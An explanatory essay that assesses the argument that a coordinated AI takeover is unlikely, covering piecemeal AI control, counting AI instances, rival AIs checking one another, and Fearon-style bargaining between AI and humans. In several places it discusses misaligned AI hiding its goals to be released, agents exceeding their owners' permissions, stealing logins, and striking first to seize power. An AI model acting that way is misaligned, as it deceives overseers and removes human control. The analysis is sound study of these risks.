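# Is a coordinated AI takeover unlikely? The gap between piecemeal AI control and a single global system

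## What the argument says

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over the world's main decisions and resources against the will of humans, who cannot reverse it. The term does not cover a dictator who seizes power using obedient AI, since a human would still rule. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction, referring to a loss of control "to AI systems themselves". The usual fear is of misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with those its developers or users intended.

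Some people think an AI takeover is unlikely because the AI in use today does particular jobs for particular owners. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a group of AI programs that trades shares for a fund, another group that recommends actions to military commanders, and a program that sets fuel prices at a German petrol station. These systems have nothing to do with one another. A great many of them would have to act together to rule the world, and it is hard to see why they would when they belong to rival firms and governments that give them unrelated work.

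Laid out as premises, the reasoning runs:

1. AI now controls only separate, limited domains.
2. Ruling the world means controlling many domains at once.
3. Many independent systems run those domains.
4. Independent systems with different owners and goals will not cooperate to seize power.

So a coordinated AI takeover is unlikely.

A domain is any area of activity that someone has to run, such as a power grid, a payments network or an army's supply chain. Premise 1 is that AI control is currently piecemeal, with separate systems each handling limited tasks under separate owners. Premise 2 is that a ruler would need unified control, in which one agent, or a group acting as one, directs many domains at once.

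Premise 2 is close to true by definition, but it leaves open how many domains are enough to rule the world. Control of bakeries, for example, is unnecessary. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post about a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one participant suggested that the armies of all the countries in the northern hemisphere might be enough. If fewer domains are needed, fewer systems would have to cooperate, and premise 4 offers less protection.

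The four premises also leave a gap. Even if ruling requires control of many domains, and many systems run them, those systems need not cooperate, because one could take the others' domains by force, theft or persuasion. The argument must therefore also assume that no single system can do this. Even if all four premises are true, they count only against a takeover that many systems carry out together, as the word "coordinated" in the conclusion indicates.

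### Two versions

The present-tense version rests on how little AI controls now. It depends on premise 1, that AI handles only separate and limited domains, and premise 2, that ruling requires control of many domains, but not on the other two premises. Even if every AI system in use today secretly belonged to one conspiracy, the conspirators would control only what those systems already control, which is far too little if premise 1 is true. This version also assumes that AI systems could not quickly acquire the control they lack. It becomes weaker with each new domain that people hand to AI, so it gives a sceptic grounds for calm this year but no forecast for ten years from now.

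In the structural version of the argument, even very capable AIs would remain many and divided. This version doesn't need premise 1, because AI could run every port, bank and army on Earth and a sceptic could still expect no takeover, as long as the systems had different owners and goals and each blocked any other that tried to take everything. The argument depends instead on premise 3, that the systems are many and independent, and premise 4, that such systems will not cooperate to seize power. Both must stay true as the systems become more capable. If they hold only for weak systems, the argument is no different from the present-tense version.

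Something like the structural idea goes back at least to 2007, when the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a talk at Stanford that a member of Grace's reading group later transcribed. Omohundro expected AIs to think too fast for humans to monitor them. He proposed a large ecology of humans and AIs under a common constitution, in which AIs would watch other AIs and would have an interest in stopping any that broke the law. People would have to design that system. The structural version is bolder because it treats division among AIs as normal, and holds that competition between owners would produce it without anyone arranging it.

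Evidence for one version of the argument does little to support the other. An AI assistant's failure to book a flight is evidence of what AI can do now, but not of whether more capable systems would form an alliance. Likewise, fierce rivalry between two AI companies is not evidence of how much of the world their products run.

### What counts as one system

Premise 3 involves counting AI systems, which is difficult. A model is the trained network, which a developer produces once at great expense. An instance is one running copy of it. An agent is an instance that takes actions toward a goal, such as sending emails or changing a machine's settings. Hammond and colleagues likewise reserve "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but admit the boundary is not always clear.

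*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a household example set in 2030. A phone app running the model Claude offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. The owner taps "Yes", and Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them measure the network, and others consult an analysis service that runs on a different company's model. A cluster of small, cheap agents based on a third model probes the router, and the household's Alexa, which manages the home automation, joins in. There is one Claude in this story if we count models and eighteen if we count instances. Each instance has its own task and acts on it, so there are also eighteen Claude agents.

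Arbel and colleagues argue that counting them as eighteen parties or as one does not settle the matter, because an AI's goals do not reliably belong to a model, an instance or a single conversation. A cluster of copies may share one goal, pursue competing goals, or do some of each.

Software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects the computing resources that train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of instances of it. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that those copies could work on unrelated tasks or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate". The takeover argument therefore depends heavily on whether instances or models are counted as the parties that must coordinate. A sceptic who counts instances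 will think there are too many parties to conspire easily, but there are only a handful if each model counts as one.

### Coordination, collusion and independence

Coordination means several agents fitting their actions together, whether or not anyone intended it. Motorists who all keep to the left are coordinating, though hardly any of them have agreed with the others to do so. Collusion is coordination among AIs that serves their own tasks or goals against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

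Lawyers and economists usually use "collusion" to mean a secret arrangement between parties who ought to compete, such as firms that fix prices. Hammond and colleagues explain why the word needs a broader meaning for AI. It may make no sense to say that simple programs intend to collude, existing law may not forbid what they do, and AIs can collude when they share a goal as well as when they are rivals. The sequel to the household story shows how small the step from coordination to collusion can be. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the improved connection has been borrowing nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. The AIs had coordinated and arguably colluded, since they served their task in a way the owner would have forbidden, but nothing in the story suggests that any of them had power as a goal. Premise 4 concerns much more ambitious collusion, so examples of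 petty collusion weaken it only a little.

The structural version of the argument relies mostly on the systems' choices being independent. The less one system's choice to join or refuse a plot helps us predict another's, the more independent the two choices are. Suppose a takeover needs ten systems and each has an even chance of joining. All ten would join about once in a thousand cases if their choices were fully independent, but in half of cases if they always chose alike. Separate ownership does not guarantee independence, because two systems shaped by a common cause can act alike without communicating.

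### Why the singleton became the standard picture

People who imagine an AI takeover tend to picture one machine in charge of everything, an idea that owes a lot to Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

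In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. It could then form a singleton, a world with only one top-level decision-maker. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so that decision-maker may have final goals that no human shares.

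How large a lead an AI would need to dominate the world depends on its opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that could wreck civilisation but could not survive the retaliation would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

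Having the lead also does not mean using it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives the example of the United States at the start of the Cold War, and reports Bostrom's view that many of the reasons for human restraint would not apply to an artificial system. For example, few people would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might be willing to.

This picture probably appeals partly because it has one agent with one set of goals, so nobody has to explain how rivals come to trust each other. It also accounts for the irreversibility, since Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. People who expect humans to stay in charge of AI have found the idea just as useful. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect that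 whoever first builds superintelligence will keep it under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. By 2022, Holden Karnofsky was calling the case from superintelligence and advanced technology the "standard" argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

It had doubters from early on. In the discussion under Grace's post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that very fast gains in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without gains that fast, Christiano saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

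Bostrom's concept of a singleton is also broader than the single machine people picture. It includes a democratic world republic as a possible singleton, and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. A singleton "need not be monolithic", and one could form if all sufficiently advanced agents came to hold the same values. Showing that no single machine will rule the globe therefore doesn't rule out a singleton made of many AIs. Nor does a takeover strictly require a singleton. If three AI powers divided the Earth between them and none could subdue the others, there would be no singleton, but humans would still have lost control.

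### Where the objections strike

One objection to premise 4 is that AIs would join forces against humans. Karnofsky considers the hope that many companies and governments with AI would produce a balance of power, and replies that what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. The reply holds if the AIs have goals unlike ours and are willing to coordinate, but it depends heavily on that condition. Karnofsky deliberately sets aside why AIs would turn on humanity and asks what would happen if they did. The essay shows clearly how much depends on premise 4, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

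Other critics say that a takeover needs no alliance, which they can argue without disputing premise 4. Some reject an unstated assumption of the argument and say that one system with a decisive strategic advantage could take over the other systems' domains without partners. Others dispute premise 3 by counting differently. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs, and concluded that about ten "minds" would get to decide almost everything. By that count, a takeover would still need an alliance, but a smaller one. A gradual transfer of power to AI systems challenges premise 2, because no single agent would have to direct many domains at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this slower route separately from takeover by misaligned AI.

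These critics can all accept premise 1. They are mostly talking about systems more capable than today's, or more deeply built into the economy, and can grant that AI's control is piecemeal for now. The present-tense version of the argument depends on whether that is still true at the end of 2026, which is a question of fact.

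## The case from how little AI controls today

The argument from how little AI controls today is strongest when it doesn't rely on AI being stupid. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor provide most of the support for this version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed the world. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future.

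"AI as Normal Technology" describes AI today, predicts its foreseeable future and advises on how to treat it. The description alone shows only that AI has not taken over yet. To argue from it that a takeover is unlikely, a sceptic must also assume that AI systems will not quickly acquire the control they lack. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, and if they are right, that assumption holds.

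### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled the debate. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split it into two concepts, "capability and power". Roughly, capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is how much it can change in the world. A model might be able to manage a hospital's drug orders as well as the chief pharmacist does, but it has no power over the drugs until the hospital gives it a login. Much of the power an AI could have is authority like this, which a person or organisation grants and can usually take back.

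Katja Grace (2022) reaches a similar view in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because his society has accumulated knowledge for millennia and runs banks, shipping and instant messaging. An AI could probably learn the knowledge by reading the internet, and Grace guesses that it would do so better than people do. But what it could do would also depend on its place in society. A person's power varies enormously with whether others employ them, listen to them, pay them or elect them president, and humans may choose to give AI systems few of these advantages.

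Most people gain influence by selling their work and keeping the wages, but an AI's wages would normally go to its owner. Grace allows that an AI could still gain a little influence, for example by slipping material that also furthers its own goals into advertisements it writes, but this is a slow way to accumulate power.

Grace also doubts that being somewhat cleverer than a person gets an AI very far. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann. This point is weaker than it was in 2022. Grace was comparing a society with a single mind, and accepted that a large set of AI systems might outdo a large number of people. The comparison between groups is now more relevant, because Amodei expects that a developer could run millions of instances of one model.

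Lack of trust can also keep an AI out of a job it would do perfectly well. An employer who cannot tell what an AI system values, or how it will behave in an unusual case, has a reason to prefer a human. Grace argues that a slightly misaligned system does the job a little worse, and that even a well-aligned one is risky to use if nobody can check that it is well aligned. So where trustworthiness matters and the AI isn't hugely better, Grace expects that the job will often go to people working with simpler AI tools.

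The obstacle is real, but it weakens as AI improves. Grace points out that an AI might be useful enough that people accept the risk. People also come to trust an AI that behaves well, and a misaligned AI could pass the same trial period as an honest one by behaving well for as long as that served it. Grace mentions that a system might pretend to have the goals its developers want so that they will release it.

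### Why adoption is slower than invention

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process of society reorganising around it. A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell gives an example from law. Creating the next language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

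Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later limits depend little on how good the model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the time individuals need to learn a tool from the time organisations and laws need to change around it. The second is much harder to predict. They note that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

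Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against assuming that people use the AI they have access to. A company can release a new AI feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most of them may ignore it. ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had been available for almost a year when they were writing, but fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

Medicine shows how organisations limit AI's authority even after they adopt it. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Those figures are now old, but Narayanan and Kapoor attribute doctors' caution to more durable causes. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation, they argue,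 all penalise a doctor who simply lets AI decide.

Many separate organisations would therefore have to decide in an AI's favour before it was given enough control for a takeover. Hospitals, banks and armies each decide what to hand over, and each has to consider lawyers, regulators and rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "points of leverage", and argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. For example, an AI could redesign itself overnight and still lack access to a hospital's computer systems.

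An AI might steal a login that nobody chose to give it. Theories of how technology spreads describe people choosing whether to adopt it, so they are little use for predicting what an AI would do without permission. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes a similar point, imagining thousands of nearly identical copies of a model far more capable than humans. The commenter thinks it plausible that these copies would find ways to pursue their goals that people could not easily prevent or even detect.

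Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a separate argument. They say their economic and safety cases are largely independent, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic case is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is that people can keep AI under control without first aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard. Someone who cites slow adoption as a reason not to fear a takeover also implicitly relies on the safety case. Slow adoption limits only how much control people give to AI, and preventing it from taking more requires good security and oversight.

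### How much people have delegated

In the US Census Bureau's latest regular survey of businesses, 25.0% of establishments used AI, up 0.4 percentage points, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Use is above 60% among computing and publishing firms, while growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day.

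Three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI, and five in six employees do not use it on an ordinary workday. These figures support the sceptic's case, and they probably still overstate AI's influence. For example, a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menu counts as a business that uses AI, even though the chatbot has no authority over anything.

The surveys could also understate AI's control. They may count a bakery and a bank's payments centre as one establishment each, though only the payments centre would be useful to an AI trying to take over. The firms that adopt AI fastest write software for everybody else, and AI companies use their own models before their customers do, so barriers to adoption are lowest at the firms closest to the most capable systems. Even there, people have kept a good deal of control. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most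 of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Neither survey covers what an AI may do without checking first, which is the figure a sceptic needs. Personal agents give some idea of it. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for its more expensive subscriptions and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, is already widespread. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

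That is roughly one person in forty across the two countries. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object that setting up an account is not the same as using it, and that six weeks is too short for people to change their habits. They made that objection about ChatGPT, which gained its first 100 million users in about two months before its growth slowed sharply.

The objection is a good argument that AI has changed people's lives little, but a weaker one that people have given it little authority. Someone who connects an email account and a payment card to an agent and then forgets about it has delegated as much authority as someone who uses the agent every hour, because the permission remains until somebody withdraws it. Unused permissions don't raise productivity, but a misaligned agent could still use them.

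But this authority covers only a person's inbox and some of their money, and the agent has to go through banks, shops and email providers to reach anything larger. Ten million such arrangements would give an attacker plenty of opportunities for fraud, but not command of a power grid or an army. On the evidence of these surveys and products, premise 1 is still true in December 2026, because people have formally put AI in charge of very little, even though it does a great deal of work.

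### A snapshot and a trend

AI could control much more in a few years than it does today, and its abilities have grown very quickly. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and measured how often judges thought the results were at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. A table in that report gives scores of about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

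The 2.5% figure, which might be taken as evidence that AI would remain harmless, was out of date after thirteen months. Narayanan cautions in slides for a World Bank talk that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. That is a fair criticism of exam-style tests, but it is harder to apply to the test behind the 2.5% figure, because its tasks are jobs that people pay for.

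Narayanan and Kapoor's argument did not rely on the 2.5%, however, and they had explained why a higher score would not refute it before the score rose. Their 2025 guide says their framework predicts slow change "not because capabilities will hit a wall", but because the effects come slowly even when capabilities improve quickly. They wrote that anyone persuaded by a disappointing model had misunderstood the thesis, and that a new breakthrough should not put anyone off it either. On this view, the Remote Labor Index measures capability, while a client still chooses the freelancer, sets the job, judges the result and pays for it.

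The Census figures give this reply some support, since business use has risen slowly while the scores rose quickly. But they do not show that adoption doesn't depend on capability. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so the figures aren't directly comparable across the whole period. Businesses have also adopted AI faster than they expected. Lichtenberg reports that use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier, and that 28.2% expect to be using it in six months.

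Grace's point about trust also gives a reason to expect that firms will eventually delegate more to AI as it becomes more capable. A firm that refuses to trust an AI gives up whatever the AI would have added. That was almost nothing when agents could do one freelance job in forty, but it is much more at two in five, particularly if a competitor is less cautious. The regulatory barriers in medicine or air traffic control may well survive this pressure for a long time, but a marketing agency has no such barriers.

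Few people want to keep some of the barriers, either. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace. But they want to ease some bottlenecks. For example, they want to know how to make drug testing faster, because clinical trials slow the arrival of new drugs. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and resist AI to protect them. This is reasonable as policy, but it means that a sceptic cannot count on all of today's barriers lasting, because even the people who describe them best hope to reduce some of them.

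The possibility that most worries them about their thesis is recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own progress. They have given it more prominence over time. In the 2025 guide, they said that their argument held even if AI came to improve itself, because the obstacles to power are external, and acknowledged only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. In July 2026, Narayanan included the exception when stating the thesis, telling a machine-learning conference in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". Narayanan named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause, but was not very worried about it, and argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

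Kapoor and colleagues gave part of the reason for their confidence in the November announcement. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can easily check success, at which AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is sensible because results on the Remote Labor Index changed so much in thirteen months.

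Even if the thesis holds up, it applies only for a limited time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which AI is far more advanced and people spend more and more of their working time controlling it. Of what comes afterwards, they say, "We do not know." Grace accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run if they keep getting more capable and nothing else changes.

It is also unclear how much control people would still have by then. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. If that reading is right, managers could remain formally in charge of an organisation while approving choices they had no time to examine. Surveys of whether businesses use AI would not show whether this had happened.

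### Narrow permissions, general systems

The AI systems in Premise 1 each handle limited tasks, but today one general model can draft a contract for one customer and debug a payroll system for another, in separate instances. Each instance is narrow because of what its owner has asked it to do and which accounts and tools it can use. People often take the premise to mean that the systems themselves are limited, which was accurate when making a chess program read an X-ray would have meant building a different program.

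The argument is weaker if AI's control is piecemeal mainly because of limited permissions, since that control could then become much less piecemeal without any advance in the technology. Removing a limit on ability takes research, and outsiders have some chance of seeing the change coming. But somebody can widen a permission in seconds, by connecting a bank account or ticking a box that lets an agent act without asking.

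Narayanan and Kapoor would probably accept the description but draw a different conclusion from it. They write in their guide that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, and a permission is one such limit. Banks similarly rely on restricted access, audits and the law to stop clerks from misusing customers' money, and a clerk who is clever enough to run the bank still doesn't control it.

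The reply is good as long as people stay attentive and the limits hold against the system they are meant to restrain. A single setting is easy to change, but a bank has thousands, each with different people responsible for it, and an AI trying to widen them all would need many of those people to agree. The need for so much agreement also slows adoption. It gives less protection where one company can change an agent's permissions for all its customers at once, or where an agent can find a way around them.

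## The case that many competing AIs would hold one another in check

Wider permissions alone would not defeat the structural version of the argument, which relies on many rival AIs blocking one another. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a running series of forum notes, describes how such a world might work. Barnett expects AIs with goals unlike ours to join society instead of overthrowing it, by campaigning for legal rights, taking jobs and trading their labour for property.

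In 2023 Barnett posted an outline of the argument for this view and asked for criticism. Barnett accepts part of the usual takeover story, that some AIs will develop goals different from ours and hide them while they are weak, but doubts that a single AI, or a group acting as one, would then violently seize the world. Competing AIs of comparable power would probably make that impossible, and an AI that could do it would probably gain more by trading.

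### How unevenly power is spread

Barnett predicts how power will be divided among AIs from how it is divided among people now. The wealth of individuals, the power of nations and the revenue of businesses all roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have far more than everyone else, but one holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total. Barnett argues that, without better evidence, we should expect something similar among AIs and think it unlikely that any one agent could easily take everything.

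Forecasts of this kind depend on which past cases we compare the future with. One commenter suggested comparing the power of different species, where humans are far ahead. A sceptic could answer that a dominant species often leaves others in peace. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, and humans have good reason to protect bees. But bees have no say in how humans run the world, and humans have also wiped out species they barely noticed.

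Organised force within a country is another awkward comparison, because a stable government normally has far more than 80% of it. Wealth and revenue may be spread as widely as they are partly because a government with that much force protects property.

The 80% figure also concerns a single agent, and several AIs with 20% each would leave humans with very little. Barnett responds separately to the worry that the AIs would act together, arguing, for example, that copies of a model need not share goals.

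In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the economist Robin Hanson explains why power might stay divided. He expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many suppliers selling similar systems that improve gradually. He argues that people mostly harm each other through relationships such as those between landlords and tenants or rival armies, and that competition limits the harm. A tenant can move out, and an army has to consider the other armies that might oppose it. AIs that took over these roles would face AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers.

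A large, sudden lead could remove these limits, but Hanson thinks one is unlikely. He argues that progress in a narrow field often comes in jumps, but that these average out over a broader field, and "mental tasks" is a very broad one. An insight that let one system overwhelm every other power would therefore not fit the history of innovation. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to extrapolating from trends in this way, arguing that similarity among past cases does not directly show how probable a theory is.

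Competition between AI developers has looked more like Hanson's picture than like a race with one runaway leader. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* had one dominant American company, but the group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) has three, about a month apart, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A month's lead matters little if AI improves at the speed of most technologies, but it could matter a great deal if AI were rapidly improving itself.

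Even a breakthrough takes time to turn into power. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) gives the example of nuclear fission. Scientists discovered it in 1938 and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, but even then the United States did not control the world. Rivals can use the same science to catch up, and they need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to build than enough power to dominate. The example is less reassuring for software because a developer can run a better model on the computers it already has, whereas a bomb requires factories and uranium.

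### Whether people would notice and respond

Hanson also thinks people already know how to deal with a system that stops obeying. If an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped sending them to the right places, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole company or army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals can stage coups too, and Hanson thinks the usual precautions against coups mostly work. Liability insurance could cover bystanders' losses from an AI that drove a car or flew a plane.

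Insurance is a reasonable way to deal with a crashed car, but it only works if the insurer and the courts still function afterwards. Hanson also says that one owner's loss of control does not much threaten other owners. That is true of most firms but much less true of armies, because neighbouring countries have good reason to worry about who commands them.

Barnett likewise expects people to have time to react. If AIs gradually become better at coordinating, power should also concentrate gradually, and people could reverse course once they saw the harm. A commenter replied that people often fail to stop harms they clearly see. Climate change has continued for decades after people noticed it, and countries still keep nuclear weapons ready to launch on warning of an attack. The United States effectively banned Covid testing early in 2020, when the danger was already visible. The commenter expected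 dangerous AI to develop over a few years and people to waste most of that time.

These are selected failures, and people have controlled other hazards, such as the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But competition makes it harder to reverse course with AI, because a company that restricts its own system loses ground to rivals that don't. The rivalry meant to keep AIs in check therefore also gives each owner a reason not to restrict its system first.

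In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam makes a political case for having many AIs. In what Naam calls a Singleton world, safety depends on trustworthy people building one superintelligence perfectly. In a Plural world, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world, but considers concentrated power the cause of some of the last century's worst catastrophes. Naam therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to spread widely.

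That is a reason to want many AIs, but it does not show that they would restrain one another. A reader, Rod Deyo, agreed that there would likely be many models but saw no reason to expect this to be safe. He compared it to a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Many competing systems protect well when defending is about as easy as attacking. If one attacker can release a pathogen that nobody can stop, having more well-behaved systems helps much less.

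### Why trade usually beats war

Barnett also doubts that an AI would attempt a takeover even if it could win. It would have to compare what it could gain by force with what it could gain by working and trading under the law. War uses up resources, and the attacker may lose. Human weakness would make victory easier but also less useful, since weak humans pose little threat.

The standard model behind this reasoning comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asks why rational states ever fight when both know that war brings losses they could avoid by agreeing beforehand.

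Suppose A and B are disputing something they can divide, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and A and B lose c_A and c_B from the war whoever wins. Fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If they agree that A gets a share x, B keeps 1 − x. A prefers the agreement if x is more than p − c_A, and B prefers it if x is less than p + c_B. Any x between those two values is better than war for both.

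For example, suppose an AI would beat humanity with probability 0.7, and war would reduce what each side gets by 0.1 of the total. Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the AI and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both. The width of that range, 0.2, is the combined loss that the two sides avoid by not fighting.

A commenter on Barnett's outline objected that if victory let an AI build on an astronomical scale, even a war that set it back fifty years could be a negligible loss. In Fearon's model, the costs of war are measured relative to the stakes, so an enormous prize makes them tiny. With costs of 0.001 for each side, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks to between 0.699 and 0.701, but it does not disappear. The size of the prize is therefore not enough to make war rational, but it does mean that a small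 disagreement about the odds can rule out a settlement. If the AI put its chance of winning at 0.71 and humans put it at 0.70, no settlement would be acceptable to both.

The model assumes that neither side prefers a gamble to its average value. An AI that was indifferent between a certain half of the prize and an even chance of all of it would meet this condition, and would still want to avoid the damage war causes. The model also assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Powell (2006) argues that when they cannot, the underlying problem is still commitment. For instance, two sides could draw lots for an indivisible prize if each trusted the other to accept losing.

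A peaceful bargain might still leave humans with little. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 0.95 and it would still lose 0.1 by fighting, it would accept no less than 85%, leaving humans with at most 15%. In Barnett's alternative to takeover, humans would probably keep legal rights and perhaps a lot of wealth, but they might become powerless relative to AIs. The trade argument is therefore a better case against a violent takeover than against humans losing control.

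### When bargains fail

Fearon argues that rational states fight mainly because they cannot credibly share private information or cannot trust each other to keep an agreement.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how private information can prevent a bargain. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its plan would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that was stronger than people thought could have the same difficulty.

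In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the bargaining model to AI. He argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail between AIs and humans because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot easily interpret how the systems work internally, and AIs and humans analyse information differently. An online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired the paper.

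Two sides with the same information can still go to war if neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Suppose an AI has an 85% chance of beating humans if it strikes first and a 55% chance if they do, and that fighting loses each side the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. The AI will attack unless it gets at least 75% of the stakes, and humans will attack if they have to give it more than 65%, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, but it can make other disputes harder to settle.

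Shifting power is a more common motive. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia was becoming stronger. Even if Russia had promised not to press harder in the Balkans later, nobody could have made it keep that promise. A declining state in this position attacks, Fearon writes, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to countries and describes problems of trust as a major reason they might fight before one of them develops superintelligence.

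The most serious reply to Barnett's outline applies the same idea to a misaligned AI. People could use powerful AI to make rapid progress on alignment, and aligned AIs would then take away any advantage that misaligned ones had over humans. A misaligned AI that was ahead might therefore expect its lead to be short and act before losing it. Another commenter pointed out that even if alignment research failed, an AI would have the same reason to hurry if it thought the next generation of AIs would have goals it disliked.

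The effect can be large. Suppose the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year but only 0.2 from next year onwards, and it values each year at 90% of the one before. If control of everything for one year is worth 1, control forever is worth 10. If war costs each side 1, attacking now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to the AI. Humans could offer it everything this year, worth 1, but from next year they could safely cut its share to 0.1, because war would then get it nothing better. Those later years are worth only 0.9 today, so peace is worth at most 1.9.

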